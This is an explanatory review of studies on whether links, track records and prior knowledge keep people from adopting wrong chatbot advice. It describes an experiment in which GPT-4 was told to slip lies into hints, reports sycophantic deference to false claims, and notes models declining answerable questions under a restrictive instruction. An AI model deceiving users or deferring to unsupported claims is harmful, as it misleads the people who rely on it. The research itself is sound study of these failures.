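# Do sources, track records and prior knowledge protect people from misleading language-model advice?

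## What counts as context, and what counts as protection

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about health, law, travel and much else, and some of the answers are wrong. Advice is misleading here if it points to a wrong answer, whether the model erred, worked from false information or followed an instruction to deceive. Researchers have studied whether people are less likely to follow such advice when it comes with a source, when they have a history with the adviser, or when they already know something about the subject. The findings come from language models playing the user, controlled experiments with people, studies of free conversation and search, and records of products in everyday use, and these kinds of evidence partly disagree. Some of the disagreement probably arises because "context" and "protection" each cover several different things.

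A person asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The chatbot answers yes and gives three links: one to the CIA's World Factbook and two to websites of population statistics. The answer is wrong, because Brazil has roughly 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. The question, figures and links come from the materials of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, who deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The person therefore probably doesn't know the answer. What could still keep them from accepting the wrong answer?

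### Four kinds of context

They could open the Factbook, find two population figures and divide one by the other. The Factbook is then reference material, because a person can use it to work out the right answer independently of the advice. Text already on the screen can also be reference material. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), participants planned purchases and trips with an assistant while a brief with their requirements stayed on the screen. In one reply, the assistant recommended a smart lock on a two-week timeline when the brief called for installation within one week, and anyone who compared the two texts could catch the mistake.

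Links that a person never opens may still affect them as provenance cues, which are signs of where a claim comes from, like a citation or a quotation marked as verified. Kim and colleagues point out that such cues might lead people to click and check, or to take the mere presence of sources as a mark of credibility and defer. It matters a good deal whether a study recorded clicks, because the same links can be a route to reference material for one reader and only a cue for another.

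The person may also remember how the chatbot did on earlier questions, which is its track record. This helps only if they found out which of those answers were right. Experimenters can show participants the correct answer after each decision (ground-truth feedback). Outside the laboratory, someone who has asked the chatbot many questions but checked none of the answers has hardly any track record to judge it by.

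The last kind of context is what the person already knows, which may be only that Argentina and Colombia are populous countries too. In *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025) see a paradox in relying on this knowledge, because people can be sure of not being misled only if they already have the right answer, and then they had little reason to ask. This is somewhat overstated, since partial knowledge can be enough to make an answer look odd. But prior knowledge is still weakest where people most want advice.

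Knowledge and track record also depend on each other. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes how a person who gets no feedback can estimate an adviser's reliability from how often the two agree. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the person is right with probability p, the adviser is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). If the person is right 80% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 74% of questions, and an adviser who flips a coin agrees on 50%. But if the person is right only half the time, every adviser agrees with them on 50% of questions, so they can't use agreement to tell good advisers from bad ones. Giving more weight to agreement on answers the person feels sure of improves the estimate, provided that they are more likely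 to be right when they feel sure.

The phrase "prior correct answers" is particularly confusing because it can mean the adviser's earlier right answers or the user's own right answer before the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied both in a single experiment. Students answered 30 reasoning questions alone and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, which gave it a good, mixed or bad record. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had first answered either correctly or incorrectly, and the model always argued against that answer. When the advice is false, the two kinds of prior correctness may well have opposite effects. The adviser's run of right answers gives the user as much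 reason to believe false advice as true advice, while the user's own right answer is a reason to reject the false advice.

### The judge-advisor design

Most of the controlled experiments use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision, and the "advisor", a person or program, makes a suggestion. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) takes these terms from organisational psychology. A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the usual sequence. Participants read a profile of someone, chose between two predictions about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

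Without a first answer, given before the advice, researchers can't tell whether a person who ends up with the adviser's wrong answer was misled or held that answer all along. With one, each trial on a yes-or-no question falls into one of eight patterns, depending on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 of them collected a first answer. The Brazil experiment instead showed participants the question and the chatbot's response together, which is closer to how people use a chatbot but doesn't show what they believed beforehand.

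Studies that ask participants for a first answer before showing them advice may understate how readily people adopt advice in ordinary use, though it is hard to say by how much. Few people write down their own view before they consult a chatbot, and someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) recounts older research which found that people tend to overweight their own opinion and discount advice that is far from it. Smaller design choices also matter. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first answer, because nobody in a pre-study with ten students had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saved time, but participants soon learned that any advice meant disagreement.

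### The measures

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. Raees and Papangelis found it reported in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Accuracy depends heavily on how often the adviser is right, which the experimenter decides.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the person ends with the adviser's answer. Overreliance is adoption when the adviser is wrong. For numerical answers, the weight of advice measures the degree of adoption. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines it as how far the person moves from their first forecast toward the recommendation, divided by the distance between the two. If someone first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 140, the weight is 0.4.

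A raw adoption rate needs a baseline, since people who are unsure change their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues use the formula (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected rate of switching by chance therefore ranges from 0% for someone who is certain to 50% for someone who has no idea. This baseline averaged 40% on the questions their students were least sure of, so a 50% adoption rate would have been a weak effect there but a very large one on questions people felt certain about.

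People can also reject wrong advice without noticing the mistake. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, when the assistant went straight to its recommendation, participants asked for changes to 61% of the replies that contained a planted error but named the error in only 38%. Some of those who asked for changes without naming the error just wanted a different option.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that make use of the first answer. In the form that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives them, they come to this:

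- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person ended up right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person stayed right.

Of these measures, one minus relative self-reliance comes about as close as any to the everyday meaning of "misled", because it counts people who had the right answer and abandoned it after wrong advice. It leaves out people who started with a wrong answer that the advice then confirmed. The plain overreliance rate includes them, so two studies using different measures can report different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour.

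Measuring change in confidence reveals shifts that a yes-or-no answer misses. Jones and colleagues score this change by direction. A student who goes from 60% confidence in one answer to 40% confidence in the adviser's answer has moved 100 points on a 200-point scale. They halve this and report a change of 50. Direction matters because, according to the advice research summarised in *Right, No Matter Why*, people grow more confident in their final decision after advice whether or not they take it, so a rise in confidence alone cannot show that anyone was persuaded.

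### Selective protection and general distrust

Suppose a study finds that a cue lowers the adoption of wrong advice from 60% to 40%. The cue could be protecting people, or it could just be making them more suspicious of advice in general. The figures in the following table are invented and are for yes-or-no questions, where a person who rejects wrong advice ends with the right answer.

| Invented condition | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Accuracy if the adviser is right half the time | Accuracy if the adviser is right nine times in ten |
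|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| With a general warning | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| With a passage from the source | 78% | 40% | 69% | 76.2% |
| With a fluent explanation | 90% | 70% | 60% | 84% |

The warning lowers the adoption of both wrong and right advice by 20 points. It makes people more suspicious of all advice but no better at telling good answers from bad, and when the adviser is usually right, their accuracy falls by 16 points. In a study that gave participants only wrong advice, the warning would look like a success. The source passage is the only cue in the table that gives selective protection, which means a fall in the adoption of wrong advice without an equal fall in the adoption of right advice.

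The last column shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of protection. When the adviser is right nine times in ten, the source passage raises overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, because the two points lost on the many questions with right advice nearly cancel the twenty gained on the few with wrong advice. The fluent explanation raises accuracy the most, but only because it makes people more likely to follow the advice, and someone who followed all of it blindly would score 90%.

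Whether two reductions are equal also depends on the scale. The warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, but it removes a third of the wrong adoptions and only a quarter of the right ones, so a researcher who reported proportions could present it as mildly selective. In odds, which many statistical models use, right adoptions fall further than wrong ones. Percentage points are the most useful scale here because, when the rate of right advice is known, they translate directly into right and wrong final answers.

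The invented rows in the table have real counterparts. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made its recommendation. They accepted 76% of correct replies and 52% of faulty ones unchanged, compared with 61% and 39% among participants who were asked nothing. Both rates rose by similar amounts, as they do for the fluent explanation in the table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against interpreting the higher score as better discernment. The two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues can even move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on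 Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to adopt correct advice than those who saw explanations by features, but less able to keep their own correct answers than those who saw no explanation.

The same test applies to attempts to make people trust AI more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesised that explanations shown at moments of low trust would reduce the rejection of right advice "without an equal increase" in the adoption of wrong advice. Whether an intervention aims to raise or lower trust, a study has to include both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately.

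### Why a rating of trust is not enough

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the adviser, usually on a seven-point scale. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, a distinction it takes from research on how people work with machines. A trust rating covers the adviser as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a person accepts particular wrong answers. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, someone can reasonably rate it six out of seven whether they reject all of its errors or accept them all.

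Trust ratings are somewhat informative about whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher trust-scale scores followed the AI's recommendations more often (a correlation of .425). But the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation, and following recommendations is not the same as following wrong ones.

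An intervention can also change people's trust ratings without changing their behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people in research roles at NASA to edit drafts written by a language model. Participants rated their trust in the model at 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary source links, and at 3.68 with a display that matched each claim in the model's answers to passages in the papers. But they edited the drafts by about the same amount. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the drafts scored 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with the detailed display. The sample is small, and the scale measures only how much of the wording survived, not whether that wording was wrong. Still, the trust ratings alone would have suggested that the display made people more careful with the text.

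Greater reliance also doesn't always come with greater trust. The clarifying questions in Zheng and colleagues' study led participants to accept more faulty replies but produced no significant difference in any of three trust ratings. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less, partly because of social barriers to asking.

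## Simulations in which a language model plays the user

Researchers can study misleading advice without recruiting people by having one language model, the simulated user, ask another for advice. They can repeat these conversations easily and control exactly what the simulated user has read, which is hard to do with people. The results apply to people only if simulated users respond to advice roughly as people would, and the few direct tests suggest that they may not.

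### A reading test with a misleading adviser

Hou, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation*, ran what they believed was the first experiment in which a model followed instructions to mislead its conversation partner. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The simulated user was either GPT-3.5-Turbo or the stronger GPT-4. It saw the question and could ask the adviser up to five follow-up questions before choosing one of four answers.

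The adviser was always GPT-4. It had the passage and an answer marked as correct, and its instructions were to give hints without stating the answer. It came in three versions:

- Truthful: the marked answer was right, and the adviser was to help.
- Subtle lying: the marked answer was right, but the adviser was to slip in lies that would lead the user to a wrong one.
- Wrong answer: the marked answer was a randomly chosen wrong one, and the adviser was to help. Nothing in its instructions revealed the mistake.

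The user had either no passage, a summary of 300 to 400 words, or a 2,000-token excerpt. Hou and colleagues meant this limited access to represent a person with little time to read. They ran 500 trials for each combination, and 100 for each user without an adviser.

In one conversation, the question was why a character called Walter Towne was worried about going to work. In the story, he is worried about the reports on his desk, and his lateness "seemed hardly worthy of concern". But the adviser's instructions marked fear of a demerit for lateness as the correct answer, so the adviser talked about the shop steward who enforces punctuality and how often Walter is late. Much of this was in the story. The user chose the demerit, though anyone who had read the relevant paragraph could have rejected it.

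The table gives the share of questions that the user answered correctly.

| Simulated user | Context | No adviser (100 trials) | Truthful adviser | Subtly lying adviser | Wrong-answer adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No passage | 26% | 70.6% | 65.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 36% | 74.4% | 67.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Excerpt | 39% | 72.4% | 66.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4 | No passage | 31% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
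| GPT-4 | Summary | 37% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4 | Excerpt | 43% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 70.0% |

The adviser that treated a wrong answer as correct did much more damage than the one that was told to lie. Compared with truthful advice, lying lowered the user's score by between 3.6 and 7.0 points, and the wrong answer lowered it by between 15.2 and 23.0. Hou and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made GPT-4 less prone to lie. The more harmful condition is also closer to everyday use, where a chatbot is more likely to repeat a bad source than to follow instructions to deceive.

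### How much the excerpt helped

Hou and colleagues concluded that extra context partly protects the user. For the GPT-4 user, the accuracy gap between truthful and wrong-answer advice shrank from 23.0 points without the passage to 15.2 with an excerpt. Of this 7.8-point change, 5.0 points came from higher accuracy under wrong-answer advice, which rose from 65.0% to 70.0%. The other 2.8 points came from lower accuracy under truthful advice, which isn't protection. For the GPT-3.5 user, the gap shrank only from 19.0 to 17.2 points.

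The paper reports no statistical test of these changes, but its published accuracies allow a rough one if we treat all trials as independent. The standard error of a change in the gap is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/500 over the four accuracies involved. It is 3.7 points for the GPT-4 user, so the 95% interval for the 7.8-point change runs from about 0.6 to 15 points. For the GPT-3.5 user, the standard error is 4.3 points, and the interval for the 1.8-point change runs from about −6.5 to 10 points.

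The GPT-3.5 change could therefore easily be noise. The GPT-4 change is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual threshold, but it is the largest of four changes (two users, each with a summary or an excerpt), and at least one of four is more likely to reach significance by chance than a single change is. Neither of its two parts is significant alone. The figures also don't show that the excerpt helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5, since the difference between the two changes is 6.0 points with a standard error of 5.6. These standard errors would probably be somewhat smaller if every condition used the same questions.

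The gap is a poor measure of protection because it improves when the user gets less out of good advice. The share of all trials in which the user chose the planted wrong answer is a better measure, but the paper doesn't report it directly. Its "persuaded %" is the share of the user's wrong answers that matched the planted one. Random guessing would put this at 33%, since each question has three wrong options. A user who made only three errors in 500 trials, two of them with the planted answer, would count as 67% persuaded. Multiplying "persuaded %" by the error rate gives the share of all trials. The GPT-3.5 user with no passage was wrong in 48.4% of trials and chose the planted answer in 64.0% of those, which is 31% of all trials.

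| Simulated user | Context | Planted answer, share of errors | Planted answer, share of all trials (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No passage | 64.0% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 54.4% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | Excerpt | 56.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | No passage | 66.1% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 63.0% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Excerpt | 53.5% | 16% |

Without the passage, the two simulated users look equally persuadable by the published measure, but GPT-3.5 ended with the planted answer in 31% of trials and GPT-4 in 23%. Context also looks more helpful after the conversion. It reduced adoption of the planted answer in all four comparisons, by 3 to 8 points, and two of the reductions (GPT-3.5 with a summary, GPT-4 with an excerpt) are almost three times their standard errors. Accuracy under truthful advice changed by between −2.8 and +3.8 points in the same comparisons. These results point towards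 selective protection, but the effect is small, and context sometimes moved users from the planted answer to another wrong one.

There are good reasons why it would be small. The excerpt covered around two fifths of an average passage and often can't have contained the answer, since GPT-4 scored only 43% with the excerpt and no adviser. The advice also helped. GPT-4 scored 70% with the same excerpt and the wrong-answer adviser, presumably because an adviser that answers questions about a story reveals many true details even while arguing for a false conclusion. The simulated users gave no answer before the conversation, so the results don't show how many of them abandoned a right one.

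### Correct text against false text

Several experiments from 2026 fill that last gap by having a model answer each question first without and then with a claim in the prompt, to show which correct answers the claim led it to abandon. The model doesn't play a person in these experiments, but the results are still relevant to simulated users, because a simulated user is the same kind of program with a role added.

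In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 questions on topics such as a state's minimum wage on a given date, and used them to test six openly available models of modest size (8 to 32 billion parameters). Each question came with a true statement of the answer and a false statement supporting a particular wrong option. On questions the models had answered correctly on their own, the false statement led them to the wrong option in 75.4% of cases. Adding the true statement reduced this to 21.0%.

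That is a much larger effect than the excerpt had in the reading test, most likely because the true statement gave the answer outright, whereas the excerpt might not have contained it. Even so, one false sentence led the models to choose the wrong option a fifth of the time, despite a correct sentence and their own knowledge. They chose the wrong option in 3.9% of cases when the true statement came first and in 38.1% when the false one did. Both statements came after the question, so the first may have had more influence because it was first or because it was closer to the question.

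True statements can also mislead. Wang and colleagues gave the models true statements about the wrong year, place or person, such as the minimum wage for 2016 when the question was about 2015. These alone overturned 29.3% of right answers on average, though the rate was 72.8% for one model, OLMo-2-13B, and averaged 20.6% for the other five. Correct text almost eliminated these errors (0.9%). In a separate task, the models recognised only 62.4% of such statements as not applying to the question. Even when they did, they still gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

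### Who makes the claim

Naming the source of an answer, even in a word or two, changes how often language models accept it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that a group of up to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. They made the answer right or wrong at random, so the groups were equally reliable whatever their label. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong language models 16.0% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

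The label affected the models' answers even though the prompt always included the reference passage. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong when no group was mentioned. Wrong answers attributed to language models added only a few points to that error rate, while wrong answers attributed to experts roughly tripled it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same pattern in four of the strongest recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what its user seems to believe. They took questions the models got right and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models chose that option more often when the sentence credited an expert, a textbook or several independent sources than when the user offered it as a personal belief. A result from a lookup tool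 was among the most influential sources. But for most models it made little difference whether the tool had actually returned the answer or the user only said it had, and a user can be mistaken or lie.

Telling the models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would see their answer also made little difference. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that deference to users is mostly not an attempt to please them. On their account, the models treat any claim in the prompt as evidence and give unsupported claims too much weight.

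Claims from documents usually outweigh claims from users as well. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, all older than those in the sycophancy study, on two sets of questions. In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, a claim had more influence when it was attributed to a document than when it was attributed to the user. On average, models that had the right answer kept it 41% of the time against a wrong claim from a user and 31% of the time against one from a document. These rates measure the same thing as relative self-reliance in the experiments with people, and they are low. When the model was wrong and the claim was right, the model adopted the claim 87% of the time if it came from a user and 90% if it came from a document.

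### A stated record of right answers

A simulated user has no history with its adviser unless the experimenter writes one into the prompt. Shapira and colleagues added one sentence describing a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the source's wrong answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher, which is reasonable. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time can do better than chance, and the 20% condition was not a test of a worthless source.

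Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did test worthless sources, using four-option questions and much smaller models (2 to 4 billion parameters). They measured how far a hint moved the log-odds of the suggested option, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model chooses it. A source that is right 25% of the time on such questions gives no information, and one that is never right gives a reason to avoid its answer. The two models they tested this way, Qwen and Gemma, moved towards the suggested option in both cases.

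The models took some account of the stated figure, but far too little. Raising it from 5% to 95% increased the shift in log-odds by 1.46 units in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, while a receiver who took the figures at face value would have moved by 5.89. The title refers to a hint that began "My dog thinks the answer is", which moved the log-odds by at least 2 units on average. A 2-unit shift would raise a model's chance of choosing an option from 25% to about 71% (arithmetic). Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved the models slightly towards the suggested answer, by about 0.44 units, which would raise a 25% chance to 34%. The models were evidently able to move away from an option, since they did so when a professor ruled it out.

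It is unclear whether the strongest models would also follow a source declared useless. Either way, a stated percentage is a much easier cue to use than anything most people get. Jones and colleagues found that people who were not told the correct answers followed an adviser that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right.

### Discernment or stubbornness

A model that rejects more false claims may just be rejecting more claims of any kind. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had got wrong, paired with a claim that supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted claims from the user 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it seemed far more robust. But it was also far less willing to change its answer for a source described as trustworthy (27% against 98%), and half of those changes would have been corrections.

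Instructions to be less sycophantic had a similar drawback. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources, and the two effects were strongly correlated (0.87). To look for the cause, Shapira and colleagues took two smaller models and set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers without being important for ordinary ones. The models then deferred less to users and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. So deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections seem to depend partly on the same weights, at least in models of that size.

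Wang and colleagues tested an instruction that closely parallels the general warning in the previous section's invented table. They told their models to answer only from text that applied to the question and otherwise to decline. When the text was a true but inapplicable statement, the instruction reduced wrong answers of the planted kind from 29.3% to 15.1%. It also reduced right answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined to answer in more than three quarters of cases. Declining was consistent with the instruction, but the models had been able to answer all of these questions correctly. Accuracy also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%, when the only text was the correct one.

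Training can do better than this. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting claims. Afterwards, the model kept 67% of its right answers when given wrong claims, up from 18%, but it accepted only 65% of corrections, down from 92%.

### Whether simulated users predict what people do

These results would matter little for people if simulated users behaved differently from them. The most direct comparison is Wang and Hu (2026), *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, which repeated an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw only the openings of an AI's answers, which varied in how certain they sounded, and chose to rely on the AI or look the answer up themselves. People relied on the AI in 83% to 90% of cases when it sounded certain, depending on the subject, and in 6% to 15% when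 it sounded unsure.

The simulated users often behaved very differently from the human participants. The smallest model never relied on the AI, and another relied on it in at least 66% of cases even when the AI sounded unsure. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average, whereas a rerun with 50 new people should differ by about 2.5. Mistral Small relied on confident answers only 33% to 53% of the time. Several models put the conditions in roughly the right order, mainly because they relied more on answers that sounded more certain. They were worse at predicting how reliance differed between subjects like mathematics and law, where assuming no difference would have given a smaller error.

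Wang and Hu tried describing the simulated users as people with different habits of checking answers, but this didn't solve the problem. One model's rates came closer to the human ones, but its errors about the differences between subjects grew. The comparison rests on a single small study with people and included none of the strongest models. The people also chose before they had seen a full answer, so it doesn't directly measure resistance to wrong advice. Even with these limits, the results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a simulation to estimate the rate of human overreliance.

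Simulations of other kinds of behaviour have erred in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in conversation with a user. On tasks where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8% of real ones in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded with 60% of simulated users, they succeeded with only 39.0% of real ones. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found simulated users too cautious and too close to an ideal. People tend to disclose more when they have explicit control over their information, but some of the simulations showed the reverse. No simple correction will therefore work, such as assuming that people are always a bit more gullible than the models.

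One limitation of these simulations is that a model reads without effort. Hou and colleagues shortened the passage because they could not put a model under time pressure, but shortening a text is not the same as limiting the time to read it. The model still processes all of a 2,000-token excerpt (around 1,500 words) on every trial, whereas a person may skim it, get bored after a few questions or decide that the adviser has probably read it properly. The simulations can therefore show how reference material affects a reader who takes it all in, but not whether people would make the effort to consult it.

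Simulated users also lack habits of trust. The simulated user in the reading test began every conversation with no past experience of its adviser, and its instructions didn't mention that the adviser was an AI or might be wrong. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has expectations that may have little to do with the question, and would bear the consequences of a wrong answer about a medicine or a visa. Attempts to describe such a person in the prompt have not made the simulations reliable.

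## Controlled experiments that add sources to a fixed answer

Experiments can show whether people open sources, as long as everyone sees the same answers and the researchers vary only what comes with them, such as links, an explanation or a mark of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the Brazil question is the most useful of these because it recorded which answers people adopted, separated right answers from wrong ones, and tracked who opened the links. Other experiments measured only how much people trusted an answer, and their results at first seem to contradict Kim and colleagues' findings.

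### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues began with a study to find out what people look at when they judge a chatbot's answer. In June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while describing their thoughts over a video call. One question was general, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, another was about health or law, and the third was mathematical. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

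ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended with its answer in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they ended with its answer in 9 of those. Participants who adopted a wrong answer were about as confident (6.15 out of 7 on average) as those who adopted a right one (5.97).

Participants then repeated the questions with a list of suggested prompts, which included telling ChatGPT it was wrong and asking it to try again. In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer as before. In the other three they corrected a wrong answer, but in two of those ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Confidence rose in 19 cases, far more than the three in which the answer improved, and fell in 8.

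Sources looked more promising. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and they had checked a source in 7 of these cases. One participant had accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, until they learned from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants looked at sources, they still ended with ChatGPT's wrong answer. These numbers are too small to establish much, and Kim and colleagues used them mainly to decide what to test in a larger experiment.

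### The experiment with 308 people

In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight two-choice questions. For every question, they saw one response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this and never learned whether an answer was right. Each person saw every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links.

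The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right or the wrong answer was correct. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real pages that were relevant to the question and mostly accurate. Participants could open the links but were again told not to search for themselves.

| What came with the answer | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Correct final answers overall (calculated) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Rating of Theta's justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
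|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

When Theta gave a bare answer, people adopted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the questions were deliberately hard, and wrong answers to them tend to match what people would have guessed anyway.

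Adding links protected people selectively, lowering the adoption of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raising the adoption of right ones by 6.2. If links affected right and wrong answers alike, chance would produce a contrast this strong in only about two of every thousand experiments. The rise for right answers is less certain, since Kim and colleagues report no separate significant effect for it. If we treat all answers as independent, the rise is 1.7 times its standard error, and the fall for wrong answers is 2.8 times its standard error.

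Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Without links, they raised adoption of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. With links, they raised adoption of wrong answers by 8.7 points.

Links gave people modest protection. Even in the best condition, participants accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and their accuracy on those questions was below 50%, the rate expected from random guessing between two options.

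### Who opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that offered them, and 74 did so on only some of those questions. Participants opened a link in 26% of cases. Participants in the think-aloud study checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT gave any, perhaps partly because a researcher was watching.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Opening links may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or may already have doubted the answer. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned only the presence of links, so they have good evidence that offering links reduced the adoption of wrong answers, which fell by 10 points, but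 much weaker evidence about the effect of opening them.

Even among those who opened a link, 63% ended with the wrong answer. Access to an accurate page is evidently not enough, since the reader may still have to combine figures from different pages, as with the Brazil question. When the screen showed no explanation, links increased the average time on a question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes if Theta was wrong, but only from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes if it was right. Kim and colleagues suggest that some participants were trying to resolve a conflict between the answer and the sources, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because of such a conflict.

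People who ignored the links still did slightly better on Theta's wrong answers than they did when there were no links (24.2% against 19.5%). This is harder to explain, because an unopened link should, if anything, make a wrong answer look more credible. The difference is 1.8 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil claimed a population share of more than two thirds but gave figures that make it roughly half. Another claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs but put skin at 64% and the lungs at 83%.

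People adopted 83.3% of the wrong answers that came with consistent explanations, 69.7% of those with contradictory explanations, and 73.2% of those with no explanation (the average of the table's two conditions without explanations). Consistent explanations therefore made wrong answers noticeably more persuasive, while contradictory ones made little difference.

These contradictions arose by themselves in three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not plant them, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. People might reject right answers just as readily if the explanations for them were contradictory, in which case contradictions would make people distrust right and wrong answers alike.

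The 69.7% is perhaps more worrying than the difference. Most of these participants adopted the answer even though the refutation was in front of them, in a paragraph of at most 180 words that they could read without opening anything.

### How often the model has to be right

Links alone protected people best against wrong answers, while links with an explanation led people to accept the most right ones. The other two options, an explanation alone and neither feature, were each worse than one of these on both right and wrong answers. A designer who can add both features is therefore choosing between links alone and links with an explanation, and the better choice depends on how often the model is right.

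Let a be the share of questions the model answers correctly. On the figures in the table, the percentage of correct final answers is

- 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a) with links alone
- 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a) with an explanation and links.

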